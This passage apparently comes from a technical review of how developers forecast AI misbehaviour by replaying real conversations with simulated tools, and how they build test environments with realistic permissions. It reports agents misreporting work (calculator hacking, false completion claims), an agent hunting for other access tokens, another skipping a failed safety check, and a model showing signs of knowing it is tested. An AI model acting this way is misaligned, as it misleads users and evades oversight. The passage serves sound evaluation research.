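The real rates in the study range from less than one to more than 300 per 100,000 replies, so a simple difference between forecast and outcome can mislead. Williams and colleagues use the symmetric multiplicative error, which for two rates r₁ and r₂ is:

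max(r₁ / r₂, r₂ / r₁)

An error of 1 means the forecast was perfect, and an error of 2 means it was double or half the real rate.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in calculator hacking, in which the model uses the browser tool to do a sum and behaves as though it had searched the web. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the researchers later measured 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a developer relying on the forecast would have treated a growing problem as nearly solved. For false claims to have completed a task, the simulation forecast 281.2 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 259.1. That difference of 22.1 is similar in size to the 33.5 for calculator hacking, but the forecast was too high by a factor of only 1.09.

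A ratio of two rates is zero or undefined when either sample contains no cases. The researchers therefore replace the raw rate *K* / *N*, for *K* cases in *N* replies, with (*K* + ½) / (*N* + 1). Zero cases in 100,000 replies then count as half a case.

OpenAI reports that the median error over the series was 1.5 and that the largest errors were roughly ten times that. Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

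The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because fabricated facts are far more common than unsafe answers about self-harm in every release, and any forecast that gets this ordering right will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

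### The preregistered tests

For the formal comparison, the researchers used a different score, the binomial negative log-likelihood. If the forecast rate is *p* and the graders flag *K* of *N* real replies, the score per reply is:

L(p) = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means the forecast made the observed count less surprising. The researchers subtracted the baseline's score from the simulation's in each category and averaged the differences. They used a sign-flip test to check whether chance could explain the average. If neither method is better, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so they recomputed the average for every possible combination of signs. The p-value is the share of these averages that favour the simulation at least as strongly as the observed one.

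The simulation failed the main test, which compared its forecasts with the previous model's rates. It scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The average would favour the simulation if fabricated facts were excluded. GPT-5.2 had fabricated facts in 267.7 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast 127.2 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 322.3. The score gives more weight to common behaviours, so this 2.5-fold error worsened the simulation's average more than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. This weighting doesn't fit well with the researchers' stated concern about large multiplicative errors, but they say that the multiplicative measure doesn't lend itself to statistical testing.

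The results also changed as the researchers found mistakes:

| Predictions | Against the previous model's rates | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filed before release (6 March) | Better in 11 of 20; p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9; p = 0.13 |
| Revised, outcomes unseen (20 April) | Better in 12 of 20; p = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9; p = 0.006 |
| Corrected, outcomes seen | Better in 11 of 20; p = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9; p = 0.047 |

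One mistake was a copying error in the registered analysis, which gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The error made the forecast of 127.2 look like a correct prediction that the rate would rise, as it did, to 322.3, when the forecast was actually a fall from the correct baseline.

The other mistake was in the code that turned difficult-prompt results into predicted rates. Correcting it made that baseline stronger. With nine categories there are 2⁹ = 512 combinations of signs, and the correction raised the number at least as favourable to the simulation from three to 24, giving p = 24/512 = 0.047. This is still below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say that the result should not count as confirmatory because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes. The predictions they filed before release were not statistically significant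 at that threshold.

Even the corrected baseline is easy to beat. For each category, the researchers fitted a line to the logarithms of two rates, the failure rate on difficult prompts and the real rate in use. They estimated each line's two coefficients from only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the difficult prompts about non-violent crime, so the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. Nearly all of the simulation's advantage comes from non-violent crime, extremism and sexual content.

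Williams and colleagues say the main test failed because many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and because the simulation has a fairly constant bias. The simulation had a smaller multiplicative error than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in three of the other nine. Dividing the categories this way favours the simulation, since the previous rate is bound to be wrong wherever there was a large change, and the developer can't know in advance which categories those are. Still, a developer uses a forecast to learn of changes in advance, which the previous rate can never show.

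### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated surroundings differ from the product, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate these by having it continue prefixes from its own deployment. The ratio of forecast to real rate then splits into two factors:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

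The size of the first factor is the prefix error, because only the prefixes change while the model and the simulated surroundings stay the same. The size of the second is the environment error, because it compares GPT-5.4's simulated replies with its real ones on conversations from the same deployment. The two errors can offset each other. If old prefixes double the rate and the simulated surroundings halve it, the forecast will be exactly right despite both errors.

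Most of the error in the worst forecasts was environment error, which comes from differences between the simulation and the real product's surroundings. With a perfect copy of those surroundings, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the 21-fold error on calculator hacking includes an environment error of at least eightfold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the software they used to generate the simulated replies differed from the software that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this. Calculator hacking may also be especially sensitive to how the simulation presents the browser, because it involves misusing the browser.

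Developers can measure and reduce environment error before a release. They only need to have the current model continue its own users' conversations and compare the new responses with its original ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports such a check on GPT-5.5 for disallowed content, with a median error of 1.2. The errors were larger for rarer behaviours, and most were no larger than sampling noise would produce.

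OpenAI also changed how it predicts differences between models. The card compares a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that generation, with a simulation of GPT-5.5 on the same kind of prefixes. If simulation halves a behaviour's rate for both models, the ratio of the two rates is still correct. The ratio will be wrong if simulation affects one model more than the other, for example because only the new model notices that a tool is behaving oddly.

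### Variation from week to week

Prefix error was the smaller problem, but it depends on when the developer collects the conversations. Williams and colleagues tracked each category's weekly rate while the same model was in use, leaving out weeks with little data. In the median case, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. The change between models was larger only for the most variable categories, those above the 75th percentile.

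Users' requests may have changed from week to week, but OpenAI also updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during these periods, so the weekly figures can't separate the causes. Some of the apparent difference between two models may come from the periods in which they were measured. GPT-5.4's real rates come from a single window, seven to 21 days after release, so the same forecasts might have scored better or worse in another fortnight.

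The researchers drew their prefixes from a long period to broaden coverage and even out seasonal changes. They now think the most recent conversations might have been better. A developer could test this by forecasting the same release with prefixes from several periods and comparing the errors.

### How rare a behaviour the audit can detect

The forecasts described so far concern known kinds of misbehaviour. The third preregistered prediction was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT above a certain rate. The researchers calculated that rate by assuming that their audit would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample of about 700,000 conversations.

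It might seem that the audit could then detect anything with a rate of ten in 700,000, or 0.0014%. But a behaviour with exactly that rate appears ten times only on average, and in about 46% of samples it would appear nine times or fewer. The researchers wanted at most a 5% chance of missing anything. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and divided the 5% among them, which leaves 0.5% for each. The detection limit θ is the lowest rate that satisfies:

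P(fewer than 10 cases in *N* replies at rate θ) ≤ 0.05 / 10 = 0.005

For rare events in a large sample, the number of cases follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = *N*θ, so the condition becomes:

Σₖ₌₀⁹ e^(−λ) λᵏ / k! ≤ 0.005

This holds once λ reaches about 20. The limit is therefore 20 / 700,000, or one reply in 35,000 (about 0.003%). In a product that handles 100 million replies a day, a behaviour just below the limit would occur almost 3,000 times a day.

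The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, as predicted. The significance of this result depends on the assumption that the audit never overlooks something that appears ten times. The evidence for that assumption is one retrospective success, in which the audit of GPT-5.1's simulated deployment would have found calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared with that model, before release. Calculator hacking was relatively common, so this success doesn't show that the audit would notice something subtler from only ten examples.

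The limit also applies to a sample of 700,000, and a smaller simulation is less able to detect rare behaviours. With 200,000 replies, the same rule gives a limit of 0.01%, or one in 10,000. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 contains one case on average and has a 37% chance of containing none.

### Forecasting from public conversations

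Outside researchers can't draw prefixes from ChatGPT's records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. Their predictions of which of two models would do better in a category were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but too unreliable for a decision about a single category.

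In the companion study, Sheahan and Carroll added two older models and found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, with a correlation of 0.65 on a logarithmic scale. Replaying WildChat conversations could also reveal failures specific to one model. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its real one, although the conversations took place years before any model did this. The old prefixes evidently contained requests that set off the behaviour.

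Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either, and the graders for dishonest behaviour rely on it. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error in those categories from 2.5 to 3.1 in the main study, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect varied by category, and Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, in which a model presents a guess as certain. A grader that sees only the answer can't easily detect that the model had doubts.

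Public prefixes let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, the automated testing tool, and the WildChat and Petri results ranked them almost identically (rank correlation 0.97). This is surprising because Petri's invented scenarios test for serious misbehaviour, such as deception or resisting oversight, while WildChat consists mostly of short, everyday requests.

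Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between WildChat and Petri. WildChat may measure a general tendency that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common faults, such as complying too readily or making things up, in which case neither method measures the serious risks well. Nobody outside the other companies can check the rankings against how those models behave in real use, so the agreement doesn't show that either test predicts that behaviour.

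### Forecasts for later releases

OpenAI has published simulated forecasts for later models but has not always checked them after release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the method experimental and warns of sometimes significant biases. The forecast showed more fabricated facts for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4, and OpenAI suspected that this was partly due to its privacy filter, which removes identifying details from conversations. It thought that removing these details might lead to false positives and affect the two models differently.

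By the time GPT-5.6 was ready, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. For harassment, OpenAI forecast about 56 violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 and, three months later, 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when it simulated both models with the new method, harassment was not among the categories with a statistically significant change. Most of the apparent sixfold improvement must therefore come from the change in method. OpenAI says it will make comparing forecasts with real rates a priority for future models.

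Two categories changed significantly in that comparison. OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad responses about mental health would fall by about 40%. It used a 10% significance level for each category without adjusting for the number of categories, so about one in ten categories with no real change should look significant by chance.

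The most relevant forecast for agents is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to Codex and had both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra continue each one, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. The monitor flagged 73 of Sol's runs at level 3 and 34 of Astra's, a reduction of 53%. Since both models had the same tasks, a change in what employees ask for can't explain the difference. But references to being tested appeared more often in Astra's reasoning than in Sol's, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. OpenAI published the forecast on the day it released Astra, before it could compare the forecast with wider use.

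### Limits of replay

Each simulation covers only the candidate's next turn. In the invoice example, it would include the candidate's attempt to fix the rounding test, but not its response when the programmer writes back that the fix has broken another test. It also can't show how people change their behaviour as they get used to a model. The old model wrote the assistant turns in the prefix, so the candidate often continues work that it would have done differently. In preliminary experiments on chat, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. This may not hold for long coding sessions, where an early mistake can affect hours of later work.

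Simulations mostly miss rare catastrophes. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it. The researchers suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for this afterwards, as in the stratified sampling of database migrations. This works only if the developer can tell which conversations are risky, so the researchers also recommend keeping the adversarial tests that look for rare failures directly.

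Like other usage records, old conversations contain no requests for features that didn't exist yet, so the simulation can't estimate how often those features will go wrong. The four releases in the study were successive versions of similar models in the same product. Williams and colleagues caution against taking their results as evidence that the method would still work if a model's abilities suddenly expanded.

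Checking the forecast after release does not reveal errors in the graders, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the rate measured after release. A grader that misses half of all false claims to have run a test will miss about half in both the simulation and real use, so the forecast can look accurate while the true rate is twice as high. To identify dishonest behaviour, the graders depend on the model's written reasoning for evidence of what it knew or intended. If a later model stops writing down that it never ran the test, the measured rate will fall both in the simulation and after release, and the forecast will still look accurate.

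## Simulating tools, files and permissions from recorded sessions

When the new model makes a call that isn't in the recorded session, such as the query to the exchange-rate service in the invoice example, a language model called the tool simulator has to write the reply. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI build on ToolEmu, an earlier system of this kind that Ruan, Dong and colleagues described in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2024). A simulator given only the conversation has to guess what is in the repository and how the company's services respond, so the OpenAI researchers gave theirs four sources of information about the real session.

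### Four aids for the simulator

The experiment used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with Codex. GPT-5.4 was the agent in the original sessions. In the experiment, GPT-5.5 replaced it from the final user message onward, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. OpenAI drew the sessions at random from those for which it had the full state of the code, so the results may not apply to sessions without it.

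The simulator could read the original session and return the recorded result when the new model makes the same call as the old one, or adapt that result when the call is only similar. The recording also preserves failures, such as a brief service outage. Williams and colleagues consider these important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour.

The simulator also had a container with an isolated copy of the codebase at the matching commit, plus files that the programmer had not yet added to version control. When a command needed no network or other outside state, the simulator could run it there, and the language model only had to pass on the actual output.

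The simulator can search a database of calls and replies from other conversations for examples of what a particular tool's output normally looks like. It also has read-only access to network services and connectors (links to outside applications), so it can look up what a request would probably have returned but can't change anything.

### What a 49.5% win rate establishes

To measure realism, the researchers used a discriminator, a model that tries to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones, also based on GPT-5.4. It was given the shared prefix and two versions of the final turn in random order, and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it picked the simulated version in 11.6% of pairs. With all four, this realism win rate rose to 49.5%, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid appeared to help on its own, and the gains to add up.

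The increase is good evidence that access to the real code and services makes simulated output more convincing. Parity is harder to interpret, because agents tuned the prompts of both models over eight rounds, alternately improving the simulator's win rate and strengthening the discriminator. The tuning may have removed the signs that this discriminator looks for from the simulator's output. A judge not used in the tuning would be more independent, especially if it were based on a different model, since GPT-5.4 may overlook habits in its own writing.

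The result may also mean that the discriminator was not very sensitive. GPT-5.4 chose the actions in the real turn and GPT-5.5 chose those in the simulated one, so the two versions differed in more than their tool results. In longer sessions, the prefix also included earlier work by GPT-5.4 that the discriminator could use for comparison. A discriminator that performs at chance despite these differences might also miss flaws in the tool output.

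A win rate near 50% is also an average, so the discriminator might usually identify the real session when the work involves a database and usually choose wrongly when it involves only files. Tuning could cause those wrong choices by training the simulator to exaggerate whatever the discriminator treats as a sign of real use.

Unlike the discriminator, the agent can investigate, for example by opening the file that a simulated error mentions. A transcript that ends before the agent does this may look ordinary.

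Williams and colleagues also checked behaviour directly by having GPT-5.4 continue its own recorded sessions with simulated tools. Its rates of misaligned behaviour were similar to those in the real sessions. This result matters more for a forecast than the win rate, but it covers only one model and the kinds of misbehaviour the researchers counted.

### One session, call by call

Suppose that in the recorded session about the invoice test, the old model read the file with the rounding function, ran the test, edited the function and ran the test again. The new model begins the same way but then suspects the data. It makes five calls:

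| The new model's call | Aid that supplies the reply | Possible contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Read the file with the rounding function | Original session, which contains the same call | None yet |
| Run the invoice test with detailed output | Container, where the simulator runs the test | The recorded run lost its connection, but the run in the container does not |
| Look up the exchange rate for the invoice's date | Read-only access to the service | The service has corrected the rate since the session |
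| Change the invoice total in a shared test database | None; past calls show only what a successful update looks like | The programmer's account may not have permission to make the change |
| Read the invoice back | Read-only access to the database | The database still contains the old total |

The first two simulated replies are nearly as good as real ones. At the third call, the simulator's sources begin to reflect different dates, because the codebase is as it was on the day of the session but the exchange-rate service returns today's rates. An issue tracker would cause more trouble because it may now list the invoice bug as fixed and link to the fix. The simulator would have to remove everything newer than the session, or the agent could read the solution.

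The fourth call changes something outside the container, so the simulator has to fake the result. If it reports success but answers the fifth call from the real database, the new total will be missing. The agent may then treat the update as failed and repeat it, or treat the database as faulty. To avoid this, the simulator has to keep a list of the simulated changes and apply them to everything it later reads from the service.

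The original session can also become misleading. After the new model edits the rounding function, a recorded test failure may no longer apply, even if the command is identical, so the simulator should run the test in the container. But if the recorded failure came from a dropped connection, the container won't reproduce it. The simulator then has to decide whether the connection would have dropped for the new model as well, which can't be determined from the records.

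### Keeping the simulated state consistent

Contradictions like the vanished total are a general weakness of simulated tools. If the simulator invents a customer account, the agent may use the account number in later calls, and each reply must then be consistent with that account. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) deals with this by keeping an explicit record of the simulated world. The record contains only facts that were there at the start or that were created by a tool call with write permission. When the agent looks something up, the simulator must find it if it is in the record and return an error otherwise.

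The record has to be complete at the start. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of agents in personal applications, reconstructs the state that must have existed before each recorded call and loads it into the simulated tool. Otherwise, a request for a real user fails because that user is missing from the record. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) also reports that simulators invent more when their scenario descriptions leave out facts about the system. Using a weaker model to update the record also raised the rate of invented tool output, from 1.33% to 3.61%.

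Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, tested how well language models can update such a record. They took 400 tool calls from 167 software environments and ran each one to get the correct answer. They then gave seven models the state *s* before the call, the call itself and the tool's code. Each model had to predict the tool's reply *o* and the list of changes Δ, from which the researchers computed the new state:

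ŝ′ = Apply(s, Δ̂)

The hats mark predictions. A reply counted as correct only if ô = o exactly, and a state only if ŝ′ = s′ exactly.

The models predicted the state correctly at least 99% of the time when a call changed nothing, but the best model was right only 23% of the time when a call changed something. For calls that changed something, GPT-5.4, which OpenAI used as its simulator, wrote the correct reply 75.7% of the time but predicted the correct state only 22.7% of the time. State accuracy fell quickly as the number of changes increased, from between 36% and 72% across models for one change to at most 4% for five.

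Exact matching is a strict test, since one wrong timestamp counts as failure and no model can predict the exact time. The models also ran without extended reasoning. But many of the errors were missed side effects. In the invoice example, changing a total might also change the tax, the customer's balance and the audit log, and a simulator could easily update only the total.

These errors are hard to notice. For four of the models, including GPT-5.4, at least half of the wrong states after three or more changes came with a fully correct reply. The agent reads "invoice updated" and continues, and the mistake shows up only if it later asks for the customer's balance. A discriminator can't detect the mistake from a transcript that lacks that later question.

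Liu and colleagues supplied the correct state before every call, so one error could not cause the next. In a real simulation, errors can accumulate. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models that predict how text-based environments change, cites about 99% accuracy per step in simple, structured environments. Agents' coding sessions often run to 100 calls, and even at that rate only 37% of such sessions would be free of errors, if the errors were independent.

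Running the real command, when possible, avoids the problem. *ISE* (2026), a method for producing training sessions, executes every call on a live operating system, so the agent sees real error messages and the files it actually wrote. OpenAI's container does the same for code. The language model then only has to track the state outside the container, such as the invoice database.

An imperfect simulator may still be good enough for choosing between agents. In *C-World*, Xi, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that logs each session to stay consistent, and found that models ranked much the same on it as on live services, with a rank correlation of 0.883. This result does not support using the simulator to forecast how often any agent will fail.

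Simulated tools can also make grading less accurate. *Gecko* (2026) used a language model to judge whether agents had completed their tasks. The judge's true positive rate was 96.7% when the agents used real tools and 91.3% when they used simulated ones. Its true negative rate was 87.5% in both cases.

### Copying what the agent may do

A simulator with read-only access is safe, but its own restrictions shouldn't apply to the agent. If the programmer's account in the recorded session could update an invoice, the tool has to simulate a successful update. If it returns "permission denied" because its own connection can't write, the agent faces a restriction that the product doesn't have. A simulator that can read more than the programmer could creates the opposite problem, because it may return payroll records to an agent whose credentials cover only invoices. The tester therefore has to record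 what the original credentials allowed the programmer to read and change, and apply the same limits to every simulated reply.

A simulator also needs to reproduce the product's default permissions. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs with network access off by default and can usually write only to the current workspace. With those defaults, the exchange-rate query in the example would need approval. A simulator that returns the rate without asking for approval skips a request that the programmer might have refused.

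Some of the behaviour testers most want to observe occurs only after an agent's first attempt fails. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from an internal incident log. After an authentication error, one agent searched configuration files for other access tokens without asking. Another tried to deploy software, failed a preliminary check, and retried with an option that skipped the check.

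To reproduce the token search, an environment needs a credential that fails and others that the agent could find. A copy of a programmer's working files may contain such tokens, often in files outside version control. A careful developer will remove the real secrets before a test, which also removes the agent's opportunity to misuse them. Dummy tokens in the same format and places would preserve that opportunity, provided that the simulator's instructions specify what each token gives access to.

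A simulated denial also has to match the product's. In Claude Code's auto mode, where a second model reviews actions, the agent receives a refusal as a tool result, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the program stops the agent and escalates to the user. If a script started the session and no user is present, the program ends the process. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar instruction in Codex, to find a "materially safer path" or stop and ask. An environment that returns only "denied" leaves out guidance that could affect what the agent does next.

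According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session, so the simulator has to store which the user chose. The scope of a refusal is less clear. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and recommend that permission systems distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. If the programmer refuses the change to the invoice total, they may object to that command or to any change in the data. Unless the test specifies which, a grader can't tell whether a second attempt by another route is sensible or disobedient.

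Ordinary faults need the same attention to detail. In C-World, a program between the agent and its tools can add timeouts, rate limits, expired sessions and corrupted results. *MCP-Persona* found that a baseline simulator wrote generic error messages where the real server returned specific codes. The difference matters because an agent should wait after a rate limit but log in again after a session expires. Xi and colleagues choose their faults to test how well agents recover, so the frequencies don't represent normal use. A developer could take realistic frequencies from telemetry.

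Partial failures are probably the hardest to simulate. Suppose the agent asks to correct 40 invoices and the connection drops after 31. The simulator has to track which 31 changed and the balances that depend on them. *EnvSimBench* suggests that models simulate an outright refusal well, because nothing changes, but often fail to track several changes at once.

### How often people approve, refuse and interrupt

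A realistic test also needs realistic decisions about permissions. The most detailed published figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) and from OpenAI's Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. They count different things:

| What the figure counts | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts in Claude Code | Users approve 97% | Anthropic |
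| Plans that Claude Code presents for approval | Users reject 39% | Anthropic |
| Interactive Claude Code sessions | 25% start with permission prompts turned off | Anthropic |
| Codex actions inside OpenAI | 7.2% need approval; the reviewing model denies 0.07% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Turns in Claude Code | New users interrupt 5%, experienced users about 9% | Anthropic |
| Turns in shared coding sessions | Users interrupt 4.5% | *SWE-chat* |

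The 3% refusal rate applies only to actions that trigger an approval request. Most tool calls need no approval, so a tester who refuses 3% of all calls will refuse far too many. But it isn't rare for a session to contain a refusal. With OpenAI's proportions, a session of 100 actions would produce about seven approval requests. If users refused each one independently with a probability of 3%, about one such session in five would contain a refusal. Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code's auto mode, sees at least one denial by the reviewing model in about 10% of its sessions.

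Users' decisions depend on what the agent asks to do, so refusing 3% of requests at random would still imitate them poorly. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners consider the risk and scope of an action, whether it fits the task, how well they know the agent, and where it is running. They were more comfortable with limited, low-risk access than with destructive actions or sensitive data.

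People are much less careful than these answers suggest. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in an artificial environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also comparing them with a feature it wanted to make the default. But the decline within a session fits the common explanation that people stop reading prompts when they see too many.

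Developers' own accounts show a similar gap. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. A simulated user who examines every command would therefore be unusually cautious, even if modelled on a programmer who examines every line of code. The survey also found that the freedom developers give their agents varied more between people than between activities, so a tester should vary permission habits across simulated users as well as across tasks.

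Many users avoid the approval prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, new Claude Code users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Those figures predate the change of default. Experienced users also interrupted more often, which suggests that many of them had stopped approving actions in advance and instead watched the agent and stepped in when needed. The most common reason for an interruption was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A simulator whose tools always return results immediately gives users less reason to interrupt.

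Agents also stop on their own. In Anthropic's sample, 12% of Claude Code's stops were to request missing credentials or access, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation. If a test environment gives the agent every credential at the start, the agent never needs to request them, so testers can't see whether a new model would ask for missing access or try to get around the restriction.

### What a test without refusals measures

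The size of the resulting error depends on how often access fails and how differently the agent behaves when it does. Let *f* be the share of sessions with a refusal, *q₁* the rate of misbehaviour in those sessions, and *q₀* the rate in the others. The overall rate is:

r = f q₁ + (1 − f) q₀

If *f* is 10%, as in Gusto's sessions, and the agent looks for a way around the restriction in 5% of sessions with a refusal and misbehaves in 0.1% of the rest, the overall rate is 0.59%. A test that grants every request measures only *q₀*, or 0.1%, and understates the overall rate almost sixfold, while a test with a refusal in every session measures *q₁*, or 5%, and overstates it more than eightfold. A tester can still oversample refusals to estimate *q₁* precisely and then reweight the results, as with the database migrations.

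Granting every permission can also exaggerate the harm, because the rates above count what the agent attempts, and the product's controls would block some of those attempts. In Anthropic's study, people approved about 86% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode allowed 11% of the same commands. An environment that carries out all of them would overstate the harm slightly for users who approve actions by hand and about ninefold for users of auto mode. The developer can avoid this by recording attempts separately from completed actions and applying each permission mode's controls afterwards. This works only up to the first blocked action, because after that the agent would have been responding to a refusal that the test never gave it.

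## Building working copies of applications

Language models that simulate tools often fail to keep the records behind their replies consistent. Ordinary software avoids this by storing its records in a database. If a tester builds a working calendar, a meeting that the agent moves stays moved, and a program can compare the records before and after the session. But someone has to write the application and invent everything in it.

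Saving a copy of a site's pages rarely produces a working application. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) reports that cloned versions of sites such as Amazon and Yahoo often lost login, filtering and search, because these features depend on software that the saved pages don't include. Several research teams therefore rebuild applications from scratch and have coding agents write most of the code.

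### How Microsoft built six applications

Fara-1.5 is a family of small Microsoft models that operate a web browser from screenshots. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026, *Fara-1.5*) built six applications to train the models on tasks that require a login or can't be undone, such as sending an email. The six are email, a calendar, media streaming, a marketplace, appointment scheduling, and a console for managing machine-learning experiments.

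The process starts with recordings of people using the original application. A coding agent turns these into a specification, then writes the pages, an interface that lets programs use the same functions, and a database. The first version usually has buttons that do nothing, missing cases and records that change inconsistently. People review it and the coding agent revises it, typically three to five times, until it behaves like the application in the recordings.

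Human review is hard to skip. *WebHarbor* (2026), which copied 153 websites, examined 26 copies in a pilot. Thirteen had visual faults, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow functions. The coding agents often overlooked these faults, but people noticed them easily.

Next, a script fills the database from a description of an invented person. The email application contains the inbox of an employee at a small IT firm, and its invitations, project discussions and regular correspondents are consistent with one another. A language model with access to the database and the pages then proposes tasks. Because it can query the database, it can also store the correct answer or intended change with each task.

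Some generated tasks will be impossible, perhaps because the coding agent left out a button. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by having an agent carry out the intended solution in a real browser, with a limit of 50 actions. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 (74%) passed. In *ScaleWoB* (2026), coding agents write both the applications and the programs that check the results, and people verify every environment and task before release.

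The last component is an end-state checker, which examines the database after the agent has finished. Fara-1.5's checker lists every row that differs from the starting database, and a language model decides whether these differences match the intended change. For tasks that only require looking something up, the checker compares the agent's answer with the stored one. Checkers can be wrong, so *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) has people inspect the checker's code along with the site and the task.

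Awadallah and colleagues tested the models on tasks kept out of training. Fara-7B, an earlier model trained only on the open web, completed 18.8% of them. The 9-billion-parameter version of Fara-1.5 completed 71.8%, and GPT-5.4, which had produced the training sessions, completed 79.4%. On calendar tasks, the rate was 11.6% for Fara-7B and 77.3% for Fara-1.5. The test used the same applications as training, so these figures don't show how well the skills carry over to other software.

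### Depth and training transfer

Awadallah and colleagues built only six applications because they think shallow environments add little, however many sessions an agent completes in them. *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Microsoft, defines an environment as deep if an agent can use the interface to complete every workflow its tasks require, and each workflow leaves a change in the database that a checker can identify. A copy of a bank doesn't need a mortgage page if no task involves a mortgage, but a booking site on which the agent can't set the number of guests is shallow even if it has many pages.

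The effect of training also depended on the depth of the environment. Training in shallow environments lowered a model's success on live sites from 80% to 75%, while training in deep ones for the same domains raised it from 80% to 85% in one case and from 48% to 65% in another. In a test of 40 tasks, a five-point change would be only two tasks, so the increase to 65% is more convincing. Repairing a single environment raised the score of a model trained in it from 16.2% to 38.5%.

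*GUI-GENESIS* (2026) builds a small separate application for each task, with only the logic that the task needs. This makes the code easier for a model to write, but an agent can only make the mistakes that the application allows. For example, it can't buy the wrong kettle from a shop that sells only one. To make such mistakes possible, *WebHarbor* includes plausible alternatives and near misses.

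Awadallah and colleagues copied four public websites (Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub) to test whether skills learned in copies transfer to the real sites. Training on sessions in these copies raised a model's success rate on the live sites from 73.4% to 83.4%, with gains on all four. The comparison model had trained on only a small amount of data from unrelated sites, so some of the gain may come from more practice with browsers in general.

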